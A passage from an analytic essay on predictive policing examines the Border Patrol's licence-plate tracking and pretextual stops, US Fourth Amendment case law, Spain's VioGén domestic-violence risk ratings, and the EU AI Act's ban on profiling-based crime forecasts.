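The best case for acting on such lists comes from focused deterrence, a strategy in which police and community partners warn the small number of people most involved in violence that further violence will bring a swift response, and offer them help such as job training or treatment. The warning gives a person a reason to stop, and the help makes stopping easier. A 2012 review cited by Saunders and colleagues found the strategy promising for reducing crime and violence in a community.

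That evidence offers only limited support for the two lists. In the programmes reviewed, police and community members chose people from their own knowledge, without a statistical model. Nearly all the studies measured crime across an area and didn't follow the people who were warned, so they can't show whether those people changed their behaviour. During the Chicago pilot, only one of 22 districts used anything like focused deterrence. Its commander visited listed people or their families with someone from a non-profit organisation that arranged services. Fewer than 5% of the people on the list lived in that district, and the researchers couldn't find out whether any of them accepted help.

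In Pasco County, the help was usually a small card with the names and contact details of 20 organisations, and several families said they had never received even that. The manual emphasised pressure and warned that the strategy would fail "if the offender does not feel the pressure". Kennedy, whose research the office cited in its policies, condemned the programme as a combination of "junk science and bad policing". A warning can deter someone only if he can avoid the consequences by changing what he does. Dalanea Taylor, one of the plaintiffs, had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest when deputies said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". The Institute for Justice obtained an email in which one deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

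The same forecast could have led to very different visits. Nobody needs authority over Cole to offer him a training course or warn him that his friends' killers may be looking for him, because he can ignore the offer and the warning. Deputies who come back at night and question his sister until the family moves away are trying to control how he lives, and they would need a legal power to do that.

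A high score doesn't give the police any new right to act against a person, and the deputies in Pasco relied on powers they already had. Anyone may knock on a door, and deputies may cite a homeowner for an overgrown lawn or arrest someone when they have probable cause. The sheriff's lawyers could therefore defend many of the individual acts as lawful. But the county has lawn rules to keep its streets tidy, and a deputy who measures the grass because a teenager in the house has a high score is using those rules to punish the family for a crime that nobody has shown the teenager will commit.

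The office has since replaced its "prolific offender" category with "focused offenders", whom it chooses without a scoring formula. Its lawyers say that deputies have at least reasonable suspicion that each focused offender committed a particular crime under investigation. If the office keeps to that standard, deputies who visit these people will be able to ask about a crime that has already happened.

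## Stopping drivers on a forecast: the US Border Patrol programme

The US Border Patrol starts with passing cars, whereas deputies in Pasco County started with people already in their files. Cameras record number plates on roads across the country, an algorithm picks out drivers whose journeys look unusual, and local police pull some of them over for a minor traffic offence without mentioning the real reason. Tau and Burke (2025) revealed the programme in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, written for the Associated Press, a news agency. They interviewed eight former officials and reviewed thousands of pages of government and court records.

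### From a number plate to a traffic stop

The Border Patrol, part of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), began the programme about a decade ago to catch smugglers and has since extended it far inland. It hides some of its cameras in roadworks barrels, and it placed one near Phoenix, more than 120 miles from the Mexican border. Agents can also use licence-plate readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, and they have had access to private companies' readers. For a time, they could search at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through one company, Flock.

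Each reader photographs a plate, converts the image to text and stores it with the location. With enough of these records, the agency can see where a car usually goes, which it calls a "pattern of life". The American Civil Liberties Union of Maine traces the phrase to aerial surveillance in the Iraq war, when analysts searched for people planting roadside bombs. On American roads, the algorithm flags abnormal journeys, such as a quick trip to the border region and back, for a person to inspect. Tau and Burke couldn't determine what counts as a quick trip or an odd route.

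If agents find the journey suspicious, they may message police near the car. An officer then finds a traffic offence, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the driver's view, and uses it as the reason to stop the car, ask questions and try to search it. Police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because they wall off the federal tip from the official explanation.

The forecast is that the car may be carrying drugs, smuggled people or the proceeds of crime. It is about what the driver is doing now, unlike Cole's risk scores, which were about what he might do over the coming months. An officer who searches the car therefore soon learns whether the forecast was right.

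CBP told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution. It declined to describe how it uses the readers in practice, citing national security. The policies may well be strict, but drivers can't tell from this reply what they allow.

The agency's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass intelligence to local police, according to *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. Cox identified two of them, one based in Laredo, Texas, and the other covering part of the Canadian border from Spokane, Washington. CBP has refused to say how it acquired the financial records, according to *CBP’s Predictive Policing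 Units Have Financial Data*, an article by the privacy group EPIC.

*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes similar stops in several states. In September 2025 an officer pulled over Grace Knowles, who was driving from New Orleans to Florida on a long road trip, and told her she had been in the left lane too long. Because of a gap in the cameras' coverage, his system had no record of her car in New Orleans, so he doubted that she had been there and relaxed only when she produced a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He later said that he worked for the FBI and that her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. Stanley thinks the Border Patrol programme may have been behind the stop.

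### An hour beside Interstate 35

Alek Schott sells products to pipeline companies. In March 2022 he drove from his home in Houston to Carrizo Springs, near a large oilfield, for a business meeting. Federal agents knew he had spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border and had met a female colleague there in the morning. At the Border Patrol's request, Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, stopped him on the way home.

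Babb accused Schott of drifting over the line at the edge of the road. He had Schott sit in the patrol car, questioned him about his work and his trip, and said he didn't give tickets because he was looking for smugglers. When Schott refused to let him search the truck, Babb called for a drug dog. *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, an account by Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice, cites body-camera footage in which the dog's handler gestures a split second before the dog jumps up at the truck. The deputies treated the jump as an alert, searched for nearly 40 minutes and found nothing. Babb let Schott go after more than an hour, remarking that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens".

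Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had stayed in his lane. He sued in 2023, and the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) named two deputies, the sheriff and the county as defendants, but not the Border Patrol. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic offence never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The Pasco County residents also had to prove a policy or custom, but they settled before a jury could consider it.

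Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) calls the verdict a victory against dragnet policing, and the verdict may well discourage other counties. But it doesn't establish that police are forbidden to choose drivers by forecast. Schott could prove that Babb's reason for the stop was false, which few drivers without a camera could do. If Schott had drifted over the line, the county could have defended the stop much more easily, though not everything that followed.

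### Suspicion of a person and of a crime

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a traffic stop counts as a seizure. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, roughly a dozen times between them. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted them down and found guns. The Supreme Court upheld the stop. It required an officer to have "specific and articulable facts" which, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify the intrusion. Lawyers call this standard reasonable suspicion.

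The men hadn't robbed anyone, so *Terry* lets police act on a kind of forecast. But the detective based his forecast on what he saw those two men doing, and he could explain to a judge why it suggested a robbery.

The Court applied the standard to the Border Patrol in *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975). Agents in southern California had stopped a car because its three occupants looked Mexican, and the Court held that this wasn't enough to justify the stop. It said agents may consider other facts, including how close the road is to the border, the usual traffic on it, and the driver's behaviour. Travel patterns can therefore contribute to reasonable suspicion, and facts that look innocent separately can be suspicious together. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), however, the Court rejected a stop based mostly on traits shared by "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". People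 who drive to an oilfield, stay overnight and drive home seem to belong to that category.

*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) is the best precedent for supporters of stops based on probabilities. A deputy checked a pickup truck's plate and learned that Kansas had revoked the owner's driving licence. He stopped the truck without seeing who was driving or noticing any traffic offence. The US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the stop was reasonable, because the owner of a vehicle is often the person driving it.

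But the deputy in *Glover* needed to infer only that the owner was driving, because if he was, he was committing an offence. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the deputy reasonably suspected that "a specific individual was potentially engaged in specific criminal activity". In Schott's case, the agents had identified the right man and knew where he had been, but his journey was legal. They also needed a reason to think that someone who made such a journey was smuggling something, and Babb's description of what he was looking for covered drugs, people and "all those things like that".

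Statistics could provide that reason. Suppose the Border Patrol showed a judge that 40 of the last 100 drivers with a particular pattern had been carrying drugs. That should arguably count for at least as much as a detective's impression of two men outside a shop. The local officer wouldn't need to know the details, because *United States v. Hensley* (1985) allows police to make a stop on another agency's bulletin if that agency had reasonable suspicion. The Border Patrol could therefore defend its forecasts openly, but it would have to reveal the pattern and prove the figures, which it doesn't have to do when a traffic offence is used to justify the stop.

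### The traffic code supplies the authority

In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in an area of Washington known for drugs saw a truck wait a long time at a stop sign, turn without signalling and speed off. They stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the officers had made the stop to look for drugs, not to enforce traffic rules, which plainclothes police wouldn't normally do. The Court unanimously held that the officers' motives didn't matter under the Fourth Amendment because they had good reason to believe the driver had broken traffic law. A driver who thinks police chose him because of his race has to bring a separate equal protection claim.

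Under *Whren*, police can use a forecast to choose which driver to follow, then stop him for a traffic violation. They can usually find one, since almost everyone breaks some traffic rule on a long drive. Babb said in his deposition that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Because the violation justifies the stop, the forecast never has to amount to reasonable suspicion, and nobody has to show that it is accurate.

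In Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's case, the traffic offence was apparently real. In February 2025 he was driving parcels from families in South Carolina towards the Mexican border. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him at the Border Patrol's request for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He agreed to a search, which turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash and the vehicle. By then the employer had spent an estimated $20,000 on lawyers. Gutierrez Lugo could challenge the arrest, but under *Whren* he would have little chance of challenging the stop.

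There are reasonable arguments for the rule. Judges are poor at reading officers' minds, and a speeding driver has no right to escape a ticket because the officer hoped to find something worse. Police must also choose which speeding drivers to stop, and a tested forecast might be fairer than an officer's hunch. One former Border Patrol official described the programme as a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents had always used. But the cameras follow millions of people, far more than an agent watching one road could. The rule did limited harm when officers had to notice each driver themselves, and it may do much more when a computer can search the whole country for someone to follow.

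Even after a real traffic offence, police may not prolong the stop for a dog sniff without reasonable suspicion of another crime, the Court held in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015). An officer who has only a travel pattern to go on therefore has an incentive to find something suspicious in the driver's answers. Babb told Schott that he had called the dog partly because Schott seemed "real nervous", though Schott's lawyers say the video shows him calm and direct. Reason's *The 5th Circuit rejects qualified immunity for cops who searched a driver* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court covering Texas treated it as clearly established that officers can't stop someone without reasonable suspicion and then "concoct a fabricated traffic violation". *Whren* still applies when the offence is real.

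#### Keeping the forecast out of court

The traffic offence is enough to justify the stop, so police have little need to mention the forecast. Babb testified that his reports usually described a whisper stop with the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge". He had deleted a WhatsApp chat in which he and federal agents discussed drivers, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where and how it uses its hidden cameras.

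Agencies have some reason for secrecy, since smugglers who knew the pattern could change their routes. To protect that secrecy, a court could let a judge and the defence lawyer examine the forecast in private. But if neither knows the forecast exists, the lawyer can't ask whether the camera misread a plate or whether half the town makes the same trip for work. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, warns more generally that software is starting to replace the evidence that is supposed to restrain police. In one example, an immigration officer testified about a raid based on a lead from a mapping tool but didn't know what data the tool had used, so the officer couldn't have explained the lead to a judge.

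Courts also disagree about whether police may search plate records without a warrant. *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (Reason, 2026) quotes a federal judge who called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports the opposite result from a California court, which dismissed a challenge to searches of data from more than 500 readers. The court followed an earlier decision that drivers on public streets can't reasonably expect privacy. That reasoning is persuasive for a single camera recording a car, but less so for months of records that show where someone sleeps and whom he meets.

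### When the search finds something

One night in May 2026, Kyle Olson was driving across Montana with cannabis. He told 404 Media that he works on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking the cannabis home to Wisconsin. Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol stopped him because a tinted cover and a luggage holder partly hid his number plate. "Just so you know, that's our reason for stopping you," Beck told him. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. He says the authorities later also charged him with possessing cannabis with intent to distribute.

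During the case, Olson received a government document in which a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane team gave a different reason. The agent explained that he reviews financial activity to develop intelligence for local police, and that he had flagged Olson. So police chose Olson because of a forecast, and then found something illegal in his car.

Under US law, a forecast doesn't justify a stop just because it turned out to be right. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. He did have one, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the officers because suspicion must be "measured by what the officers knew before they conducted their search". Whether Olson's stop was lawful therefore depends mainly on whether something was covering his number plate. If so, the stop was probably lawful under *Whren*, and the officers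 didn't need the forecast to justify it. If not, finding the cannabis afterwards can't justify the stop.

This rule sometimes lets a guilty person go free, so it needs a better defence than the fact that courts have always applied it. The strongest reason for it is that it protects people like Schott. If finding contraband made a stop lawful, police could stop anyone and find out afterwards whether the stop was legal. Schott and Olson had the same rights when the patrol car pulled out behind them, but officers would have to justify only the stop of Schott, whose car was empty. Schott is also less likely to be in court to challenge the stop, because he hasn't been charged.

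It isn't clear that the forecast about Olson was right. The team looks for unusual financial activity, so it may not have predicted cannabis, let alone impaired driving. If the forecast was only that the car might be worth searching, almost anything illegal that officers found would seem to confirm it, including an unlicensed gun or a passenger's unpaid fine.

A record of successful forecasts could help justify a later stop, because police have it before they make that stop. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to drug dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), holding that a dog's good performance in training or certification can give police reason to trust its alert, as long as the defendant can challenge that evidence. By the same reasoning, a forecast from a system that had proved reliable in controlled tests might one day be enough by itself to give an officer reasonable suspicion. The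 officer's authority would still come from the legal rule that permits stops on reasonable suspicion, and the forecast would be the evidence that the stop met that rule.

### Success rates that nobody can check

A former agent who worked on the programme in California told Tau and Burke that it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another region knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. Babb's "nine times out of ten" suggests that his searches usually found nothing, if he meant it literally and wasn't just placating an annoyed driver.

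These claims may be compatible. The California agent might have requested a stop only when he had other evidence, so that few of his successes came from the pattern alone. He might also have counted successes per search, leaving out drivers whom officers questioned and released.

A rate of 85% would still be remarkable for an algorithm working alone. Suppose 100,000 drivers use a road and 100 of them are smuggling something. An algorithm that flags 80 of the smugglers and one in 50 of the other drivers would flag about 2,000 innocent people, so its flags would be right about 4% of the time. To be right 85% of the time while flagging the same 80 smugglers, it could flag only about 14 innocent drivers, or one in 7,000. An experienced agent might get closer to 85% by discarding most of the flags, but then the figure would measure the agent's judgment as much as the algorithm's accuracy.

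To check any of this, researchers would need a list of every driver the agents flagged, showing whom police stopped, whom they searched and what they found. The Border Patrol doesn't publish such a list, and outsiders can't reconstruct one from police reports that conceal the tip by giving a traffic offence as the reason for the stop. Most innocent drivers probably never learn that they were flagged. Researchers would also need to compare the results with searches of drivers stopped for ordinary reasons, since police also find contraband in some of those searches. The Institute for Justice reports that Texas police made 379,680 searches during stops in 2022 and found contraband in fewer than half.

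Secrecy therefore removes a safeguard that Justice Elena Kagan suggested in a separate opinion in *Glover*. She wrote that defendants could use evidence of how often such stops turn out to be justified, but they can do that only if they know what kind of stop it was.

### Forecasts of places

Police can also forecast where crime will happen without singling anyone out. The best-known American product was PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. It used the type, place and time of past crimes and no information about individuals. Its designers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that a burglary temporarily makes another nearby more likely. The software divided a city into boxes 500 feet square and listed the ones where officers should spend their spare time on each shift.

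In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation, tested 23,631 forecasts that the software company Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. They examined forecasts for places that police hadn't patrolled, so officers can't have lowered the success rate by deterring crime. A police captain told them the department had hardly used the software. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

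The figure may be better than it sounds, because crime is rare in any one box during any one shift. In a hypothetical city with 700 boxes and one burglary every two shifts, a box chosen at random would have a burglary about 0.07% of the time. Software that was right 0.5% of the time would be seven times better than chance, which might help a police chief decide where to send an idle patrol car. But it would still be wrong 199 times out of 200, so it would give an officer almost no reason to suspect anyone there.

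The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson analysed that problem in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012). He compared a forecast of where crime will happen with an informant's tip and with an officer's testimony that a neighbourhood has a lot of crime, both of which courts accept as part of the grounds for a stop. He concluded that a forecast shouldn't be enough by itself but could add weight to what an officer sees. Suppose the software predicts thefts from cars on Cole's street tonight. Walking home along that street doesn't make Cole more suspicious. If an officer sees him trying one car door after another, the forecast makes an innocent explanation a little less likely, though what the officer saw would probably justify the stop without it.

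The forecast would matter most when the behaviour is ambiguous. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area isn't enough to justify a stop, but that unprovoked flight from police there can be. Ferguson was concerned that forecasts would in practice reduce people's protection inside the predicted areas. If courts treated each predicted area as a high-crime area, police could more easily stop a man who ran from a patrol car there than one who did the same a street away.

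## Forecasting violence in order to protect the victim: Spain's VioGén system

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her husband, boyfriend or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely the same man is to attack her again. They use this forecast to decide how much protection to give her, whereas police in Chicago sometimes treated people who were likely to be shot as suspects. With VioGén, the most serious mistake is usually a false negative, because a woman rated as fairly safe may go home without protection from a man who then kills her.

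In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a shoe rack in their home near Madrid and beat her with a piece of it. A police officer answered VioGén's 35 questions about the case, and the software rated it low risk. Police accepted the rating and gave her no further protection, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Her husband spent one night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

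### From a report to a rating

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007, three years after Spain passed a law on violence against women. The system covered the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, puts the number of active cases at 106,992.

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out the current rules. Officers must complete the questionnaire before the woman leaves the police station. They fill it in themselves and try to check her account against witnesses, documents and the man's version. The questions include whether the violence has recently got worse, whether the man abuses drugs or alcohol, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave.

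The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes an earlier version in which totals ranged from 0 to 77. A total up to about 9 meant "unappreciated" (negligible) risk, and one above about 45 meant extreme risk. The designers wanted few false negatives and wanted most serious cases to be rated medium or above. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources police had to protect them.

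A "low" rating partly reflects the police budget, because a country with twice as many officers could have set lower thresholds for the higher ratings. Eticas goes slightly too far in concluding that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as the police have the resources to handle. The thresholds are fixed, so a woman's rating doesn't fall when many others report violence on the same day. In 2021 about 13% of active cases were rated medium or above. Outsiders can't check the formula's current weights. The psychologist in charge called it a "simple algorithm" but declined to disclose it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020).

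### What each level triggers

Each level comes with measures that police must take, on top of those for the levels below it. These are the main ones:

| Level | For the woman | Towards the man |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour contact number, safety advice, regular contact | Ask him to hand over any licensed guns |
| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home, her work and her children's schools; a shelter place if suitable | Check that he obeys any court order |
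| High | If he is still missing, discuss moving her elsewhere | Interview him occasionally, watch his movements often, ask prosecutors to seek an electronic tag |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person | Watch his movements intensively |

Police can do nearly all of this without a court order. They need a judge's decision to make the man leave the home, keep him away from the woman, tag him or hold him in jail before trial.

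Officers must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within a week and a medium-risk case within 30 days. Chicago, by contrast, left some scores unchanged for more than two years. After each assessment, an officer who knows something the questionnaire misses may raise the risk level but not lower it.

The ministry introduced a new version of the software, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and the new rules took effect in mid-2025 (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). The rules abolished the "unappreciated" level, which had covered about 45% of active cases in 2021, because some women rated at that level had later suffered serious attacks. Women who would have been placed there are now rated low. The change removes a misleading label, but protection at the low level still consists mostly of advice and contact, so these women may not be much better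 protected.

Higher ratings don't guarantee safety either, because occasional patrols leave a woman alone for most of the day. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who wanted to change her locks. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, after her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key.

### How often officers keep the rating

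The best-known figure about VioGén, that officers keep its rating 95% of the time, comes from a 2014 thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the ministry's own book on the system by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists him as a contributor, so the estimate doesn't come from a hostile outsider. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024.

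Eticas argues that because officers accept the ratings so often, the system is automated in practice, even though the rules leave the decision to the officer. The 95% acceptance rate is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it includes officers who thought the rating was too high but couldn't lower it, and officers who would have chosen the same level without the software. In Dane County, commissioners made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told the New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. If officers did this, the ministry could find out how often the rating changes their minds.

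Individual cases provide more direct evidence of deference. Hemid won a restraining order a few days after the beating, but her husband moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to court near Seville with a black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing VioGén's rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later.

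These cases can't show how common such deference is, because journalists chose them for ending badly. Studies have found little automation bias among American judges, but Spanish police may have more reason to rely on a rating, since in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

### What the deaths can show

The ministry would not release the ratings of all the women killed after an assessment, but The New York Times found ratings for 98 of them in judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022. Of these women, 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. The ratings still seem to have had some predictive value. In 2024, 83% of all active cases had one of those two ratings, and if the ratings had been unrelated to the risk of being killed, about 81 of the 98 women would have had one too. On these rough figures, women rated medium or above were nearly four times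 as likely to be killed as the others. The true ratio may be higher, since low ratings were more common in earlier years and protection probably saved some of the women with higher ratings.

The system can rank women by risk reasonably well and still miss more than half of the deaths, because so many women are in the lower groups. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. The 55 killings are therefore a doubtful count of the software's errors, though that would matter little to a woman who had stopped taking precautions because of her rating.

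Repeat attacks are common enough to give a better test. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The ratings put the two groups in the right order, but one in seven isn't low in the everyday sense, and the figures leave out women who were attacked again and didn't report it. In Kentucky, 8.6% of defendants with the PSA's violence flag were arrested for a violent crime within six months. That is in the same range as the rate for women whom Spanish police rated at negligible risk, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

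#### Forecasting a killing

Since 2019 VioGén has also used a separate scale to pick out cases that might end in a killing. Eticas cites results from the scale's developers, in which it flagged 84% of the killings in their sample and 40% of the other cases. Of the flagged cases, 19% were killings. These figures imply that about one case in ten in the sample was a killing, but the ministry says that about 0.03% of the women who have reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment.

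At that rate, 30 of every 100,000 women would be killed. The scale would flag 25 of them, along with about 40,000 women who would not be killed, so one flag in 1,600 would be followed by a killing. Nobody could justify jailing 40,000 men on this basis, but interviewing the women a second time might well be worthwhile if it saved even a few of the 25.

#### A second 56%

Eticas also reports a figure of 56%, but it measures how often the police and courts together had failed to obtain a protection order for women who were later killed. The ministry had refused Eticas access to its data, so the auditors used court records of 126 women whose partners killed them between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report. They counted the 71 women without a protection order as VioGén's false negatives. But judges grant those orders, and a woman can have both a low rating and an order, as Hemid did.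 The audit's claim that VioGén underrates women without children has the same weakness, and it is based on only 21 such women.

#### Whether VioGén prevents attacks

The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, and calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. VioGén may have helped, but the fall doesn't prove it. If more women began to report milder violence, the percentage could drop without anyone becoming safer.

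The ideal test would protect some women and withhold protection from similar women, which would be indefensible. Researchers could instead compare women just above and just below a threshold, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants in Virginia, if the ministry gave them the data. People who work on the tool have done much of the published research. In one study, they followed 3,907 women who reported violence in late 2015. They built the model on 60% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) quotes a researcher who describes the published results as relatively positive, but notes the criticism that the evaluators aren't independent.

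National totals are even less informative. Mercadal (2026) reports in *La violencia machista suma 50 víctimas mortales en 2026* that 50 women had been killed by late November, two more than in all of 2025. But about three-quarters of the women killed between 2007 and 2024 had no rating because nobody had reported the violence to the police, so no change to the formula could have helped them.

### A minimum that officials treat as a maximum

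Supporters of VioGén compare it with what officers would do on their own. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on it, told the New York Times that investigations used to depend on "the experience of the policeman". A young officer on a night shift may never have dealt with such a case, and other officers may be hostile. One migrant woman told Eticas that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers treated her well and VioGén rated her high risk. Once the software gives a high rating, an unsympathetic officer can't lower it or skip the measures that go with it.

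Critics reply that the software's rating depends only on what an officer enters. VioGén repeatedly rated a woman called Luz as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection. Hemid was tired during her interview and wanted to go home, and her neighbours said the police never spoke to them.

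Both sides are probably right about some women, since deferring to the rating helps those whose officers would have underestimated the danger and harms those whose officers would have noticed something the questions miss. Nobody has published the figures needed to say which happens more often. Still, officers may only raise the rating, so it serves as a minimum, which seems a sensible way to combine a common scale with human judgement. In the worst cases, officials treated it as a maximum. The remedy is to investigate further when the rating is low rather than scrap the scale, which would leave women like the one who had to change cities more dependent on luck.

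### The woman, the man and the state

A woman can turn down the phone number or the shelter place that police offer her. But under the Ministerio del Interior's rules, police assess her case even if she makes no complaint. If she clearly and repeatedly refuses protection, they may close the case only when the risk is low or medium and no court order is in force. They must also try to find out why she is refusing.

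A woman's refusal of help matters morally only if it is free, and a woman whose husband has threatened her may not be free to accept. The rules list fear and economic dependence as common reasons for refusing. Another woman may refuse because she has good grounds for thinking that a police car outside will provoke her husband. The risk level doesn't distinguish between these two women, yet it determines whether a refusal can close the case. Greater danger is a good reason to question a refusal more carefully, and any children have their own claim to protection, but neither shows that a woman at high risk can't decide for herself.

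The man has less say. At the high level, police may watch his movements and question him even though no court has convicted him. This resembles the visits in Pasco County, but police in Spain are responding to evidence of violence against a particular woman, and they must review the case within days. An officer who thinks the rating is too high can't simply lower it. If new information could affect the rating, the officer must complete a new assessment, which may bring it down. The rules also limit what police may tell the woman about him. In some serious cases, officers may reveal that he is already in VioGén because of another woman, but they may not say what he did. Such a warning takes away some of his privacy but doesn't restrict his liberty. A judge must decide whether to impose heavier burdens, such as a tag or the loss of access to his home.

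When the state owes a woman protection, leaving the man alone isn't a neutral choice. In 2020 González Escarraman's family won a verdict against the Spanish state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her, even though VioGén had rated that risk negligible. This duty gives officials a reason to use the powers they have, and to ask a court for more when warnings and patrols won't be enough, but it doesn't make a high rating proof against the man. A judge also shouldn't dismiss a black eye because the rating is low, since the injury is evidence about this particular woman, while the rating describes women who gave similar answers.

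Fulfilling a duty to protect also requires staff. When VioGén identifies a case as potentially lethal, its report recommends that the court order further assessments. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that a specialist prosecutor considers VioGén-2 a good tool, but that the units that assess victims are overloaded or don't exist yet in some places.

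## Banning forecasts based on profiling alone: European Union law

Spanish police use VioGén after someone has reported violence by a particular man. Since 2 February 2025, whether European Union law lets police use AI to forecast a person's crimes has depended partly on whether there is this kind of link between the person and a crime. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that predict the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Nobody may sell such a system, put it into service for this purpose or use it.

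The reason for the ban, given in Recital 42 of the act's preamble, is that the presumption of innocence calls for officials to judge people on their actual behaviour and never on behaviour that AI predicts from their profile alone. The ban has no exception for accurate tools, so a police force would break the law even if its software had never made a mistake. On this point EU legislators sided with Estlund, since being best at predicting what someone will do doesn't give a force the right to act on that prediction.

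### Which forecasts the ban covers

Profiling has a very wide meaning in EU law, covering any automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as health, behaviour or movements. Recital 42 lists some characteristics that can't support a forecast by themselves, including nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. In February 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* added examples of systems on both sides of the line:

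| System | Commission's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Presumably banned | Uses only personal characteristics |
| Screens all taxpayers for tax crimes, using dual nationality, place of birth and number of children | Normally banned | No facts link the person to a crime |
| Rates children's risk of offending partly by the risk levels of their siblings and friends | Likely banned | Rates children by their connections |
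| Helps a judge at a detention hearing, using past cases, age, income and employment | Allowed | Supports a judge who has other grounds to consider |
| Maps the risk of burglary by area | Allowed | Doesn't assess an individual |
| Looks for tax fraud by companies | Allowed | Doesn't normally assess an individual |

Pasco County's secret list of schoolchildren resembles the third example. Burglary maps like PredPol's would be legal, but if police used the score for Cole's street to help calculate a score for Cole, the Commission would treat the system as assessing individuals.

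The article covers forecasts of who will commit a crime but not of who will be the victim of one, so the first version of Chicago's list, which forecast only who would be murdered, would apparently have been legal. The article also applies only to AI systems, which the act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions or other outputs. Another recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Pasco's main list seems to have come from a computer adding up points that the sheriff's office had chosen, so the ban might not have applied to a method that simple.

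### The meaning of "solely"

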